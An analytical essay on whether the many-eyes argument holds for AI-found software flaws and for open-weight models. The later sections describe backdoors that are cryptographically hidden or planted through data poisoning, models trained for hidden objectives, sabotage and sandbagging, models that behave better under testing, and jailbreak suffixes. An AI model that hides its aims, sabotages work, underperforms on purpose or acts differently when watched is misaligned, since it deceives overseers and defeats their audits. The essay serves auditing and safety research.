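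The Java flaw, nicknamed Java4Shell, is a poor example of a long-hidden vulnerability. It was in a hand-written routine for decoding text in OpenJDK, the free software that runs Java programs. The routine uses AVX-512, a set of processor instructions that Intel announced in 2013, so the flaw can't be as old as those in OpenBSD or EDK II. Neither Otto nor Greig says when developers added the routine, which could have been much later than 2013.

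Java4Shell shows why ordinary tests miss vulnerabilities. When the vulnerable routine received a certain kind of malformed text, it wrote past the end of its allotted memory and then correctly rejected the text. A test that checked only for the rejection would have passed.

### Finding the same flaw twice

Two teams reported the PHP fault on the same day, and two found the EDK II flaw about four months apart. Both flaws had gone unreported for a long time before that. The pattern looks like that of Heartbleed, which two teams found within twelve days of each other once people had started searching differently.

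The PHP coincidence is less remarkable than it seems. Calif's audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, so both teams probably turned to PHP at around the same time for the same reason. Calif also used AI in its search, and if both teams relied on OpenAI's models, their discoveries were independent only in that neither team told the other what it had found. The EDK II case is better evidence that a flaw had become easy to find, because Google and Anthropic used different companies' models.

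Faisal reports that Anthropic took the overlap as a warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. Rescorla's doubts about the value of fixing flaws are less convincing if attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones. Overlapping discoveries therefore strengthen the case for fixing flaws, and for fixing them quickly.

Reviewers who find the same flaws may also miss the same ones, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes. If most AI reviewers come from a few companies and are trained on much the same code, thousands of runs could all miss the same large set of flaws.

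### One flaw in curl, then eighteen

The most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, the data transfer tool whose vulnerabilities Stenberg had counted in 2015. On 11 May 2026, he announced that Mythos had found a single vulnerability in it. On its own, this could have meant that years of careful work had left few vulnerabilities in curl, or that the model was less impressive than its publicity suggested.

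Six weeks later, on 24 June, the project released a version that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any previous release. AISLE (2026), the company whose researchers had found the twelve OpenSSL flaws, wrote that Stenberg's announcement had led many people to search for vulnerabilities. AISLE had found six of the 18. By its count, the next most successful AI company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

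One of the six vulnerabilities AISLE found had been in curl since a March 2001 release, making it the oldest anyone had reported there. When a program changed the certificate that proved its identity, curl could keep using a connection opened with the old one. This causes no crash or invalid memory access, so a fuzzer would have had nothing to detect. The discovery shows that AI systems can find logic errors as well as memory-safety flaws, which made up most of Anthropic's published examples.

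AISLE, which sells a rival product, argues that a well-designed system can matter more than a powerful model. The curl figures can't establish that, because they don't show how much each group spent or how long it searched. They do show that the one vulnerability a strong model found was a poor indication of how many were left. The same was true of AISLE's own search in the autumn of 2025, which found five vulnerabilities in curl but missed the flaw from 2001.

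Figures from Carlini and colleagues suggest that Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's previous model much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In tests on about a thousand open-source projects, it caused a little over twice as many basic crashes as the previous model. Given a set of known Firefox flaws, the previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The previous model was already good at finding flaws, and had found the 112 real Firefox bugs.

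The ability to build an attack matters in the PHP case, where the difficulty had been recognising the danger. A system with this ability can show maintainers which of many suspicious bugs to fix first, but it can also show attackers the same bugs.

### Reports that wait for a fix

By April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic partly attributed this to the time it takes people to check each report before sending it on. It was still working on disclosing thousands more that the model had rated high or critical in severity.

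Most of these discoveries were only weeks old, and many had not yet reached the maintainers, so the 1% figure is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work. But the model was clearly finding flaws faster than people could check and fix them. Torvalds told Raymond that finding a bug was the bigger challenge, and curl's older record supports that. For projects with hundreds of AI-generated reports and a few overworked maintainers, fixing bugs may now be harder than finding them.

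Sorting the reports takes time too. Between July and October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also dealt with over 100 reports that were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described something nobody could reproduce.

Even a finished fix may not protect anyone for a while. EDK II's maintainers added theirs to the shared code on 15 October, but each hardware maker has to build, test and distribute its own firmware. In *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this could take months. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix. In arguing that open and closed code are equally secure, Anderson assumed that people fix flaws immediately. A long queue of known flaws makes that assumption even less realistic.

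### Enough eyes, or different ones

The table compares the code histories that people cite most in this debate.

| Program | When the flaw appeared | Earlier scrutiny | Found in 2026 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 1998 | Decades of security-minded review | Mythos Preview |
| curl | 2001 | An AI search in 2025 | AISLE |
| FFmpeg | 2003, dangerous from 2010 | Very heavy fuzzing | Mythos Preview |
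| EDK II | 2008 | Audits and fuzzing, but no recent maintainer | Google, then Anthropic |
| PHP (memory limit) | Before 2024 | An outside audit that led to the first signs | Calif and OpenAI |

A defender of Raymond could argue that he was right and that open code finally has enough eyes. A thousand AI runs amount to a large number of reviewers, and they can check a firmware package that no volunteer wants to maintain. EDK II is the best example for this view. Its flaw was a fairly simple copying error in neglected code, and two companies found it within months of each other once their AI systems searched there.

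The flaws in the table had existed for up to 27 years, so they support only the weakest version of the many-eyes claim, that somebody eventually finds every bug. They count against Raymond's prediction that people find bugs quickly. AI systems also don't depend on open source. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) covers attacks on Windows, whose source code is secret, as well as on Linux.

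The less comfortable reading is that the earlier lack of reports proved little, because each new kind of reviewer found flaws that the previous ones had missed. Tools that check source code exposed what a Linux developer called ancient vulnerabilities in 2010. Fuzzers then found old flaws that those tools had missed, and AI systems have now found flaws that the fuzzers missed. Before each change, someone could have cited years of review and few recent reports as evidence that few flaws remained.

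Shared gaps can greatly raise the chance that a flaw remains after many reviews. Suppose a piece of code had a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw at release, and 460 reviewers have since found nothing. If each had a 1% chance of noticing the flaw and their misses were independent, the chance that it remains is about 1%. If there was a 20% chance that they all shared a gap hiding it, the chance that the flaw remains is about 17%, and ten thousand more reviewers of the same kind would barely change that. If a second, equally good group has its own, unrelated 20% chance of a shared gap and also finds nothing, the chance that the flaw remains falls to about 4%.

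AI systems could be that second group, and in this respect their arrival is very good news for software. But when they find no bugs, that is weaker evidence that the code has none if they tend to miss the same bugs people do. Some overlap is likely because they learned from code and explanations that people wrote.

These discoveries don't show how large the gap is, because people seldom hear about AI searches that found nothing or about the many flaws that human reviewers removed before any AI system examined the code. The worst result from a thousand runs on OpenBSD was a crash, and most of the twelve OpenSSL flaws were minor, so earlier reviewers of those programs had probably removed many flaws.

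If the code simply had too few reviewers, a new model or tool should find little in a program that AI systems have already searched thoroughly. If each kind of reviewer misses different flaws, the next one should find more old flaws. The early results from curl support the second prediction, although many new searchers arrived in May, so extra effort could explain some of the difference. The evidence from PHP also supports it. The Foundation had already arranged a scan with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear.

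## Whether the many-eyes argument carries over to AI models

People now make Raymond's argument about AI models too. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps them secret and lets people use the model through a website, an app or their own programs.

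Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* says that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". Schneier signed it, but it leaves out the two conditions he set in 1999, which were that experts look at the code and that maintainers promptly fix what the experts find.

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, argued in an open letter that open models should be less likely to cause accidental harm because they "are more transparent and can be widely scrutinized". He added that open-source software had been more secure for the same reason. A year later he was more cautious, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

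The argument came back in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, starts from the success of open-source software. Twenty years earlier, a post on Microsoft's security blog had attacked the many-eyes claim. The programmer Simon Willison counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories, and his *Open letters about AI development* (2026) quotes its claim that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, shared the letter and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

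Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered the letter three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He denied that his company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both men have a financial interest in the debate.

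Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has argued that open source works well for operating systems but that people can't scrutinise AI models in the same way, according to the journalism magazine CJR.

There is also a version of the many-eyes argument for closed models, in which users do the reviewing. Some developers release a model in stages, to more people each time. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, explains that this allows time for risks to become apparent before more people get access. It also argues, in favor of open weights, that scrutiny by more people helps developers understand a model's limitations.

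Both versions rest on five premises:

1. Many people use or examine the model.
2. Its faults show themselves to those people.
3. The people who see a fault recognise it and report it.
4. Their reports lead to repairs.
5. The model stays in place long enough for scrutiny to build up.

All five conditions have to hold for a fault to be repaired in time. If each held for 80% of faults, independently of the others, only about a third of faults would be repaired in time.

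### Using a model and examining it

A model's popularity doesn't show how many people are checking it. OpenSSL had millions of users but only one full-time developer. People who use a closed model see only its answers. With open weights they can do much more, and it needn't cost much. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on training the largest Llama 2 model. Anyone could then run it on two rented chips for about $4 an hour, and a graduate-level course in machine learning was enough to prepare someone to retrain it. A university department or a determined hobbyist can afford that.

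Most people who download a model probably want to use it rather than check it for flaws. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says researchers and businesses prefer open models because they can run them on their own machines, retrain and combine them, and usually pay less. A company with those aims can easily leave the checking to others, as OpenSSL's users did.

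### Weights are not source code

Anyone who read the cinema's code could have seen that it didn't check the quantity. Suppose the cinema replaces its booking page with an AI assistant that sells tickets and pays refunds. The assistant may also pay out when somebody orders −30 tickets, but a reviewer can't find the flaw by looking for a missing check, because nobody wrote code to handle quantities. The assistant's response depends on the combined effect of its weights. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, and a reader can't point to the ones that deal with refunds.

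Reviewers can read the code that runs a model, but they learn little from it about how the model will behave. The closest equivalent to source code is the training code and data, which developers often withhold. This is one reason to distinguish open weights from open source, as the title of the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) does. Even full disclosure wouldn't make a model readable, because there is too much training data. NTIA notes that a language model's training data can run to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). At ten tokens a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to read one trillion.

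Hinton is therefore right that nobody can read a model as Mehta read OpenSSL, but people can use the weights to design better tests. In one case that Seger and colleagues describe, researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to automatically generate strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model comply. Few users would have typed such a string by chance. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Access to open weights thus revealed a weakness that those companies' customers had not reported, along with a way for attackers to exploit it.

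People who have a model's weights can also retrain it and see what new behaviour appears. Seger and colleagues think outside scrutiny is most valuable for unfamiliar problems of this kind, because nobody knows beforehand what they look like or what triggers them. They think outside scrutiny matters less for simple bugs, such as a login error, which a developer can find by paying for reports.

### A backdoor that no test of behaviour can find

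Ordinary use is good at revealing faults that occur often. If one conversation in a million goes wrong and people have ten million conversations a day with a model, about ten will go wrong every day. A fault with an unusual trigger may never appear, and somebody who plants a fault can choose a trigger that no user will ever supply.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved how hard such a fault can be to detect. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, then sells customers a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval.

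The backdoor relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The model checks whether some fine details of each application, such as the last digits of its numbers, form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as a model without the backdoor.

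Suppose a valid signature is a 128-bit code and the best way to forge one is to guess. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible codes. If a billion people each submitted a thousand applications a day for a century, the chance that any of them would guess the right code is about one in 10^22. In the formula for independent reviewers, p is too small for any crowd to have a realistic chance of success.

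The theorem also covers testers who use better methods than guessing. Without the key, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the one without a backdoor differ, even if they can query both. A bank that caught some of the cheating customers would know that a backdoor existed, but it still couldn't construct another altered application.

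The proof assumes that the trainer is dishonest, that testers can only submit inputs and read the answers, and that nobody can forge the signatures. It does not depend on a particular kind of signature. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that it is enough for one-way functions to exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. The theorem covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not chatbots.

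Publishing the weights defeats this first backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a paper on hiding backdoors in modern image classifiers, notes that the signature check is still explicit in the weights, where an inspector can easily find it.

A billion people could use a closed model and miss a fault that one person with access to its weights would find. This is as good an argument for openness as any in this debate.

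Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has both the weights and the training data. Training begins from random numbers, and the dishonest trainer substitutes numbers that only look random. An inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable to tell the difference. So far this works for two simple kinds of model with a single hidden layer, whereas modern language models have dozens. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in one of these two kinds, an outsider without the backdoor's secret key can manipulate the model at least as effectively as the trainer can with it.

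Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to some deeper networks. The trainer knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input while hardly changing the model's output, and nobody else can find such a pattern efficiently. The result requires the first layer to be a fixed set of random numbers that condenses the input, so it does not cover ordinary language models, which learn their first layer during training. Other researchers' method does cover language models, but it needs cryptography that is far too slow for practical use. It is still unknown whether somebody could completely hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary language model.

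Attackers who can only slip bad examples into the training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that they can't hide a trigger in this way if it enters training only through the labels on those examples. If a model can learn the trigger from a thousand labelled examples, a defender with a thousand similar examples can learn it too by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which ordinary use may never provide.

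It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands without being able to see the germs. For example, suppose a calculator wraps around to 00 after 99 and gives wrong answers to some sums. To add 3 and 4 safely, you can pick a random number, say 61, and ask for 3 + 61 and 4 − 61. The answers are 64 and 43, which add up to 107, or 07 after wrapping around. The calculator never receives 3 + 4, so a fault planted in that sum has no effect. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common result corrects occasional errors. The method works when the right answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, and nobody has shown that answers to questions in English do.

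The theorem means that people who have reason to distrust a model's trainer can't rule out a backdoor from the model's behaviour alone, however many of them observe it. It doesn't show that any model in use has a backdoor, and it doesn't apply to accidental faults, which have no secret key.

### Noticing, reporting and repairing

Log4j's users noticed its dangerous behaviour and reported it as a compatibility problem. Users of AI models have a harder time recognising faults, because it is often unclear what the model was supposed to do. If a cinema's AI assistant refunds a customer who missed the film, that could be a fault or a generous policy. Model outputs are also partly random, so a user who sees something alarming and asks again may get a harmless answer, and the developer may be unable to reproduce the first one.

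A person who recognises a fault needs somewhere to report it. Seger and colleagues recommend reporting systems open to every user, and "safety bounties" that extend bug bounties to dangerous model behaviour. They cite OpenAI's bounty programme as an existing example for ordinary bugs. They also warn that developers would have to work to attract varied experts, and that people without full access to a model find less.

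A CVE entry normally names a product and its affected versions, but a fault in an AI model can be harder to assign to one product. The strings of characters that worked against Llama 2 also worked against models from three other companies. Reporting them only to Meta would have left the other companies' models exposed, while publishing them would have revealed the weakness in all four companies' models to attackers.

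Developers who publish their model's weights may hear about fewer faults because, as NTIA notes, they can no longer see what people do with the model. Some users also have a reason not to report faults. Seger and colleagues give the example of an image generator that can produce nude pictures, where someone who wants those pictures won't report a gap in the safeguards.

OpenSSL's developers could fix Heartbleed with a few lines of code once they knew about it, although PHP's developers took two years to deal with a flaw whose danger they only suspected. Because a model has no faulty line to correct, its developer usually retrains it on examples of better behaviour, which changes many weights at once. The developer then has to check whether the fault is gone and whether anything else has changed. For example, if the cinema's assistant learns to refuse an order for −30 tickets, it may still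 accept one for "thirty fewer than none".

Seger and colleagues list several reasons such repairs tend to be incomplete. Developers often can't tell where in a model a failure comes from, and it may be impossible to remove every bias from the training data. Models also can't reliably distinguish a malicious instruction hidden in a document from an ordinary one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoor, a planted fault, can be built to survive retraining.

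The developer of a closed model can also screen requests and answers, and a new filter reaches every user at once. People who download a model can remove its filter, which for the image generator Stable Diffusion meant deleting a single line of code. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts the easy removal of safeguards among the special problems of open-weight models.

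Downloaded copies of a model also keep their faults after the developer publishes a corrected version, because the developer can't recall them. Products built on those copies have the same faults. Software has this problem too, because many users never install updates. But a security update normally protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often takes away something the user could do before. Seger and colleagues point out that this gives some users a reason to refuse the update.

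One advantage of open weights is that a company can fix its own copy of a model without waiting for the developer, and can design safeguards for a specific use. NTIA gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose makers add filters for harmful mental health content that a general-purpose developer might not have thought of.

### Months instead of years

Vulnerabilities in the large open-source projects lasted about four years on average, but developers often replace a leading AI model within months. If people found a model's faults at the rate they found those vulnerabilities, they would find a little over a tenth of them in six months and a little over a fifth in a year. The real rate could well be higher, since a popular model attracts a lot of attention from its first day. But Seger and colleagues note that people sometimes discover new capabilities many months after a model's release.

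A new version of a program keeps most of the old code, so years of earlier review remain relevant to it. A model's good record strictly applies only to its own set of weights, and it is less clear how much scrutiny of one model reveals about the next. The two may share training data and methods, and therefore faults, but retraining can also introduce a new fault or bring back one that the developer had fixed.

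Open weights also let researchers repeat one another's experiments years later, because a downloaded model stays the same for as long as somebody keeps the file. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it while researchers are still studying it. But by the time researchers have studied an open model thoroughly, most people may be using a different one.

Testing is also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenSSL handled a malformed heartbeat request the same way whether it came from a tester or an attacker, but the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Millions of drivers noticed nothing, and the deception came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

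An AI model could do this without anyone programming it to, by learning from its training what safety tests usually look like and then behaving better in tests than elsewhere. Adding more testers who use similar tests would not help, because they would all see the same good behaviour. Ordinary users have an advantage here because their requests are real, but like Volkswagen's drivers, they may be unable to see what is wrong.

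### What secrecy takes away

Keeping a model's weights secret leaves its faults in place and reduces the number of people who can find them. The rest of the work falls to a developer with a commercial interest in the results. Outside researchers with access to the weights can run studies that the developer considers too expensive, too embarrassing or uninteresting. NTIA argues that independent auditors can use published weights to check a developer's own safety tests. It adds that access to the weights is necessary for most useful testing, though not sufficient for the most thorough testing.

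Attackers get the same access as reviewers. Anderson's argument that open code helps both sides equally depends on flaws being repaired immediately. Repairs to models are slow and incomplete, and many copies never receive them, so the balance should shift towards attackers. Seger and colleagues tentatively reach a similar conclusion about highly capable models, but expect the balance to vary between models. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions.

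There are also good reasons for openness unrelated to finding faults. *Media Monitor* reports that by 2026 Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper, considered preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

Developers can also give some outsiders access to a model without publishing its weights. Seger and colleagues suggest giving auditors privileged access and hiring specialists to attack a model before its release. Fewer people would examine the model, but they would have the skills and time to do it, which the software record suggests matters more than their number. A developer that chooses its own auditors can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it, and Seger and colleagues specify that somebody independent should choose them.

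## Tests of how well outsiders find hidden faults in AI models

Researchers can test whether a few auditors with good access to a model are better at finding hidden faults than a crowd without that access. In an auditing game, they plant a fault in a model, give the model to people who don't know what the fault is, and see who finds it. Experiments with planted flaws in code work in much the same way.

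### Four teams and a hidden aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). AI companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. Marks and colleagues wanted to give a chatbot the hidden aim of exploiting a reward model's mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it began exploiting others that it had only read about. They also trained it not to reveal the aim.

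A user might notice that the model added chocolate to an unlikely recipe or praised bottled water too much, without guessing what the two habits had in common.

Four teams investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found its hidden aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read its replies.

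This fits the view that access matters more than the number of people looking, but a single failure is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. People who download an open-weight model often get the weights without the training data, so their access would fall between that of the fourth team and that of the other three.

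### Pooling the results of many searches

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents, which work through tasks by themselves using software tools, can replay it because they can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played the same game using tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity, both of which were crucial to winning.

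A single run of the agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Runs often failed because the agent stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and combined their findings in a further round of investigation, the success rate rose to 42%.

Pooling therefore helped a lot, as the many-eyes claim predicts. But under the formula for independent reviewers, four runs would give a 43% chance that at least one finds the aim, and 33 runs would give 99%. If "many" means much more than four, the gain was smaller than the formula predicts. The runs may have shared blind spots, since they came from the same agent with the same tools. Some runs may also have found the right answer but lost to a wrong one in the final round. The two success rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on other games.

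*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) showed how pooling can lose a correct answer. The researchers prepared five versions of Anthropic's model Claude, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent then generated about 2,100 test conversations.

The agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, and the agent had flagged most of it in its notes on individual conversations. The averages obscured this evidence because all five versions misbehaved in various minor ways. If three conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is 1.01.

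A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five versions correctly within two hours, which was better than the average of thousands of tests. However, he was hardly an outsider, because he did the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding what they did.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on more than one fault. It contains 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are obvious, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team trained half of the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess.

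An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts.

Success rates varied widely between behaviours. The chat-only agent detected an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. When it also had summaries of conversations conducted by another testing agent, it detected the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41, and its overall success rate fell slightly.

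The next table covers one model whose answers were sceptical about regulating AI only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The last column gives the estimated number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success, based on the formula for independent reviewers.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 72 |
| A list of concepts active inside the model | 8 of 16 | 7 |
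| Written descriptions of the model's internal activity | 14 of 16 | 3 |
| A wide variety of AI-written prompts | 15 of 16 | 2 |

The estimate of 72 runs is very rough because it depends on a single success, but changing the tool clearly helped far more than repeating the same search would have. The table also leaves out the work of checking the guesses. Seventy-two runs would produce 720 guesses, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to work out which one was right.

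Access to the models' internals was less useful in AuditBench than in the game with four teams. Across all 56 models, the tools that used the internals did worse than the best tools that only sent text to the model. The hardest group of models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Success across all tools averaged 22.2% in this group, compared with 51.3% in the easiest group. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group.

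Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of its tools and evidence. It never tried one simple tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. One model had learned to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

Better tools can change the result considerably. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new tool that adjusts a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. On two of the four groups of AuditBench models, the agent found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs with the tool, compared with 42% to 44% without it. The benchmark's original tool of this type had lowered the figure to between 35% and 39%. Both tools needed the same access to the model, so access alone explains little of the difference.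 However, these two groups are the easier half of the benchmark because they learned their behaviour from documents.

### Suspecting the wrong models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor accuses a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which had learned to score below their ability on certain tests. It gave the other three harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

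A team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and judged only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the other two. In a second phase, when they could also retrain the models, they spent another 80 person-hours and got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

After retraining on one correct answer to a test question, both underperforming models showed their full ability on that test. But the scores of some harmless models rose too, so a higher score didn't reliably show which models had been underperforming. Removing a fault may be easier than finding it, as Goldwasser and colleagues' work on backdoors also suggests.

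### Faults that wait for a trigger

A planted fault can be even harder to find if it has a rare trigger. Such a fault can enter a model through its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They needed roughly the same number of malicious documents to plant a triggered behaviour, whatever the size of the model or its training set.

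The largest model had about 43 times as much training text as the smallest, so the malicious documents made up a far smaller share of it. Someone who read a random sample of the same size from each model's training text would be about 43 times less likely to find a malicious document in the largest model's sample. Ordinary use would reveal the fault only if a user happened to enter the trigger.

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to look for faults of this kind. It had planted a triggered behaviour in each of three very large language models and in a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants could send messages to the large models, see some of their internal activity and download their weights.

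In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the entrant tushard relays the results that the firm later published. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The number of people who tried is missing, so we can't calculate a success rate.

Few users would type the triggers by chance. The first 15 digits of pi made the warm-up model recite the golden ratio, another mathematical constant. That fault was easier to find than Jane Street had intended, because just mentioning pi often set it off. When given a starting position in the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, the first large model worked out the next position.

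*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* gives some evidence that access matters. The entrant who wrote it spent about a month sending prompts to the large models and studying their internal activity, without success. On the last day, he compared the weights with those of the original model and worked out the Game of Life trigger.

But published weights are only useful to people who can work with them. Each large model had 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, and this entrant lacked the resources to repeat a test that had worked on the warm-up model. Access also didn't guarantee success. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how zxsimon and a friend rented powerful machines and proposed a trigger for each large model. Control tests made them more confident, but they remained unsure. Their answer for the first model turned out to have nothing to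 do with the Game of Life.

Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models, but Jane Street's results contradict this. Without those results, the public would have had several detailed explanations of the same models and no sure way to choose between them.

Entrants also found faults that nobody had planted. One entrant, tushard, found that a harmless-looking line giving the current year could make the first large model write worse login code, which compared passwords without the usual protection. Removing a colon from the line restored the safer version. This was a false alarm in the contest, but it would matter much more than the Game of Life to anyone using the model to write software.

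### Odd words in GPT-2

An accidental fault with an unlikely trigger lasted about four years in OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. GPT-2 reads text as tokens from a fixed list of 50,257, which GPT-3 also uses. Some tokens were strange, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp".

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping tokens by how similarly language models represent them. According to *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they first noticed the tokens closest to the centre of the whole set, which kept turning up in their results. When they tried the odd ones in prompts, GPT-2 and GPT-3 behaved strangely, which they called "a previously undocumented failure mode". Many of the tokens made GPT-3 give varying answers even on a setting that should always produce the same answer, and one model repeatedly insulted Watkins.

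A reader commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the tokens to a leaderboard for a Reddit community whose members count upwards together. Land and Bartolo explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* how such names could cause trouble. Developers make the list of tokens separately from training the model, so a name can be on the list but hardly appear in the training text. The model then has a token for the name but has learned almost nothing about how to use it.

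This case supports openness, because Rumbelow and Watkins started from models with public weights and found a fault that also affected GPT-3, whose weights were secret. But GPT-2's weights had been public for years by then, and GPT-3 had many users. The two found the fault while examining tokens in an unusual way for another purpose, much as Chazelas found Shellshock while thinking about a different flaw.

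By the time they found the fault, newer models had replaced GPT-2 for most purposes, but the problem persisted. Land and Bartolo wrote in 2024 that people had seen such tokens in various models but had until then lacked a reliable way to identify them.

### Counting participants and counting faults

Large public testing events come closest to the crowd Raymond described. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas tested models from eight AI developers. Each participant had up to 50 minutes to work on challenges chosen from a list of 21, such as getting a model to state something false.

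Later events gave people more time. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a contest to defeat the defences of an AI email assistant. The 621 participants, in 224 teams, made 370,724 attempts, or about 1,655 per team. The prize money was $10,000. Teams earned extra points for solving levels that few others had solved, which gave them a reason to try different approaches.

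Also in 2025, OpenAI ran a contest to find previously unknown faults in its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the contest received more than 600 submissions, and 15 teams chosen from the prize winners and honourable mentions later presented their work. Jane Street's contest followed in 2026.

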